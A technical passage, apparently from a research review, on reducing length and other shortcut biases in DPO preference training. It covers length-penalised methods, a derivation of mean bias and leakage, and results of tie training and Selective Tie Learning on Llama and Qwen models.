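Park and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogues and the Reddit summaries. With the penalty, answers were only slightly longer than before preference training. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose a little on dialogues and fell a little on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Ordinary DPO with a high β can also produce shorter answers. The penalised models had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries than such runs at the same answer length.

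They also followed two runs on the dialogues for two epochs. Under ordinary DPO, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win rate peaked at that point. With the penalty, length barely rose and the win rate kept improving. The penalised model finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

The early jump in length seems to support the idea that models learn length first, but the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own responses. On answers that the trained models wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward, even in the penalised models. Part of that correlation would exist in any trained model, because the reward is a sum over tokens. But if length hardly affects the reward on the training data, it probably isn't the reason some pairs have wide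 margins. A stopping loss would then remove little length bias by dropping those pairs.

Liu and colleagues tested the length penalty on larger models. They trained six models on UltraFeedback, and the table shows four of them. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the average answer length in tokens.

| Method | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct | Qwen2-7B Base | Qwen2-7B Instruct |
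|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% / 167 | 38.3% / 326 | 7.6% / 173 | 34.1% / 373 |
| DPO | 12.6% / 235 | 40.2% / 393 | 10.2% / 204 | 35.6% / 437 |
| SimPO | 10.0% / 194 | 39.1% / 374 | 12.1% / 181 | 35.1% / 430 |
| Length-regularised DPO | 12.2% / 155 | 41.1% / 318 | 8.8% / 168 | 38.9% / 365 |
| LD-DPO | 16.8% / 144 | 44.0% / 308 | 12.1% / 155 | 40.9% / 356 |

SimPO's answers were 2% to 17% shorter than DPO's across the six models, but always longer than before preference training. Length-regularised DPO shortened answers more, by 5% to 34%. Its win rate fell below DPO's on two of the three base models, and its score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, fell on all three.

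The penalty may have been too strong. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.05, so a difference of 100 tokens gives a new pair a weight of 0.007 if the longer response won and 0.993 if the shorter one did. This nearly discards every pair in which a much longer response won, even when the extra length was useful. Five of the six models gave shorter answers after preference training than before it. LD-DPO had the best win rate on all six, but Liu and colleagues tried ten values of κ and only one setting for each of the other two methods.

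### Mean bias and leakage

These methods all target length. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya and colleagues ask more generally why DPO gives weight to any shortcut. With one intended feature and one shortcut, their result reduces to a short calculation.

As in the two-feature example, let the margin be w_q·Δq + w_s·Δs. Write μ_q and μ_s for the average differences between chosen and rejected responses, and S_qq, S_ss and S_qs for the averages of Δq², Δs² and Δq·Δs. When margins are small, the logistic weight is close to ½ − m/4. Setting the average gradient to zero then gives

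S_qq·w_q + S_qs·w_s = 2μ_q,
S_qs·w_q + S_ss·w_s = 2μ_s,

and the weight on the shortcut is

w_s = 2(S_qq·μ_s − S_qs·μ_q) / (S_qq·S_ss − S_qs²).

The first term in the numerator is **mean bias**, which exists if the chosen responses are longer on average. The second is **leakage**, which exists if the size of the quality difference is correlated with the length difference. In Case 1 both equal 1.2, so they cancel.

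Leakage can occur even if longer and shorter responses win equally often. Suppose that in half of the pairs the chosen response is better by two units and longer by one, and in the other half it is better by one unit and shorter by one. The average length difference is zero, but the formula gives weights of 1.33 on quality and −0.67 on length. The resulting preference for short answers evens out the two margins. This may be one reason why the reward model of Singhal and colleagues slightly favoured short answers after they balanced their data by length.

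Both terms are averages over the pairs' distribution, so collecting more pairs from the same distribution does not change them. Moya and colleagues split the drop in performance after deployment into an error from limited data, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and an error from the shift between training and use, which does not. The shortcut does harm only if its relation to quality changes after training. When they tested a small neural network on pairs where the shortcut's relation to quality had reversed, accuracy stayed near 25% however much training data they added.

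The approximation ½ − m/4 is proportional to the weight of a squared loss with its target at 2, so the formula is exact for that loss. It describes the logistic loss only while margins are well below 1. In the datasets of Singhal and colleagues, length alone would produce margins of 0.23 to 0.54, which are near the edge of that range.

### Training on ties

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in the shortcut, and a coin flip decides which one is labeled "chosen". Ties have no mean bias because each response is equally likely to be chosen, and they have no leakage because there is no quality difference for the shortcut to correlate with.

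Let d be the difference in shortcut features between the two responses. The margin on a tie is m = β·w_s·d, where w_s is here the model's weight before scaling by β. Averaging the logistic loss over the two possible labels gives

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

The slope of this average with respect to m is ½[σ(m) − σ(−m)], which equals ½ tanh(m/2). Multiplying by the gradient of m gives the gradient of the tie:

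(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d.

Training moves the model against this gradient, which brings the margin back toward zero. The intended feature does not appear in the gradient, so a tie does not directly change the weight on quality. The gradient is zero when the model scores the two responses equally, and it grows with the size of the margin. Its factor ½ tanh(m/2) is 0.12 at m = 0.5, 0.23 at m = 1 and 0.45 at m = 3. On ties, where only the shortcut can create a margin, the logistic loss therefore pushes hardest at wide margins, whereas a stopping or fading loss on ordinary pairs pushes least there.

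Ties can help even when most labels on shortcut-opposing pairs are wrong. In Case 3, the squared loss gave weights of 0.35 on quality and 0.275 on length, and the model misranked pairs in which the better response was shorter. Adding one tie for every ordinary pair, with the same length gap of 2, changes the weights to 0.55 and 0.11, and the model then ranks those pairs correctly.

These ties don't help the hinge loss. For any margin between −1 and 1, the two possible labels push equally hard in opposite directions, so a tie has no effect on average. In Case 3, the hinge weights stay at 0 on quality and 0.5 on length however many such ties the developer adds. The truncated quadratic loss, also a stopping loss, has the same solution here as the squared loss. Ties therefore work with a stopping loss only if its slope changes before the threshold.

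### Choosing the ties with the widest margins

Building ties takes effort and training on them takes computation, so Moya and colleagues study which ones to keep in *Selective Tie Learning*. They define the model's reliance on shortcuts as the average square of the part of the margin that comes from shortcut features. To first order, adding one tie reduces that reliance by an amount proportional to

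tanh(m/2) × alignment,

where alignment measures how much moving the shortcut weights against d would reduce the model's reliance, after the other weights have adjusted. A tie moves the weights against d if its margin is positive and along d if its margin is negative, so it helps only if margin and alignment have the same sign. With several shortcut features the signs can differ, and adding the tie then makes the model rely on shortcuts more.

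Calculating alignment requires the curvature of the loss, but the margin requires only running the model and the reference on the two responses. If the differences d follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as in the ordinary pairs, the expected alignment is proportional to m. The expected benefit is then proportional to

m · tanh(m/2),

which is about 12 times as large at m = 2 as at m = 0.5. A tie with a wide margin pushes harder, and its push is also more likely to point the right way. The best rule that uses only margins is therefore to keep the ties with the largest margins of either sign.

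In a simulation with linear features, the predicted effects of individual ties had the right sign 99.8% of the time. The 100 ties with the widest margins were as useful as about 300 random ones.

### Tests on language models

The earlier of the two papers tests ties on synthetic hotel recommendations. Price, distance and rating determine which hotel is better, while features such as building age and lobby size are shortcuts. Ordinary DPO ranked 92.3% of pairs correctly when the shortcuts worked as in training and 64.2% when they were reversed. With ties, the figures were 92.4% and 86.7%.

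For *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for one epoch on 5,000 ordinary pairs and chose ties from a pool of 2,000. They used a new version of the hotel task and a second task with real responses. In the second task, the safe response always wins and usually contains more copies of an inserted emoji. To make a tie, they replaced a hotel's irrelevant details or removed every inserted emoji from a safe response.

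The table shows accuracy when the shortcut is reversed and when it is unrelated to the right answer. The second test matters because ties could also reverse the shortcut, which would raise accuracy only on the first test. Sensitivity is the average squared margin on held-out ties, and lower is better.

| Ties added | Hotels, reversed (%) | Hotels, unrelated (%) | Hotels, sensitivity | Emojis, unrelated (%) | Emojis, sensitivity |
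|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 73.4 | 27.4 | 71.1 | 20.7 |
| 500 random | 74.6 | 85.7 | 5.1 | 77.5 | 5.2 |
| 500 with the widest margins | 92.1 | 92.9 | 1.4 | 81.3 | 2.1 |
| All 2,000 | 95.3 | 95.8 | 0.5 | 84.0 | 0.7 |

The ties barely reduced accuracy on ordinary hotel pairs. On ordinary emoji pairs, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 92.6% with the whole pool, as expected when a model stops using a feature that still predicts the answer. A single run with the larger Qwen3-4B showed a similar pattern on hotels. Its accuracy with reversed shortcuts was 12.7% without ties, 27.2% with 500 random ties and 62.6% with the 500 widest.

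Adding ties worked less well when training continued from the DPO model, which had already learned the shortcut, instead of starting over. The full pool raised accuracy on unrelated hotel pairs only to 86.9%. Sensitivity rose to 32.8, above its level without ties, so better accuracy does not prove that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

These are large improvements, but the shortcuts were unusually easy to isolate. Deleting an emoji does not change what a response says, but outside subjects such as mathematics, it is difficult to lengthen an answer without changing its quality. Neither paper tests ties for length or uses natural preference pairs with their original shortcuts. If the padded version of an answer is slightly worse, a coin-flip label also teaches the model to give quality slightly less weight.

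### What a developer must know in advance

| Method | Knowledge required | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping loss | A threshold | Which pairs still contribute |
| SimPO | Length of each response | The margin and the direction |
| LD-DPO | Lengths and a discount κ | The margin and the direction |
| Length-regularised DPO | Lengths and a cost per token α | The pair weight only |
| Tie training | A way to change the shortcut but not the quality | The training data |
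| Selective Tie Learning | The same, plus a model already trained on the ordinary pairs | The training data |

A stopping loss requires the least knowledge of the shortcuts and could in principle weaken one that nobody has noticed, but it relies on assumptions about which pairs the model separates first and what the model learns from the remaining labels. The length-based methods don't need those assumptions, and counting tokens takes almost no compute. But they treat length the same way whether or not it is useful in a given pair, and they don't address flattery or formatting. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length in reinforcement learning, the model became overconfident instead.

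Ties can address any shortcut that a developer can edit. When the shortcut is unknown, the developer can use responses written for other prompts as ties, as an earlier method called RRM does. These responses usually differ in content too, so the ties are no longer guaranteed to leave the intended feature unaffected.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, keep the mix of features behind human choices constant over repeated rounds of training. GPT-4o infers which of 25 features, such as conciseness or vividness, explain each choice. The method requires a list of features, but nobody has to judge which are shortcuts. They report less length bias as a side effect. Because the method preserves the preferences in the original data, it can stop a bias from growing but would not remove one that the annotators already had.

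Ties also depend on how well someone can judge that two responses are equally good. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the earlier tie paper, described a developer who has only a careful but imperfect measure of quality. The person who replied agreed that ties built with that measure cannot correct the measure's errors, but said they can still reduce a model's reliance on cruder signs of quality. If the people who build the ties share the annotators' taste for long answers, they will treat a padded answer as equal to a shorter, better one, and part of the length bias will remain.
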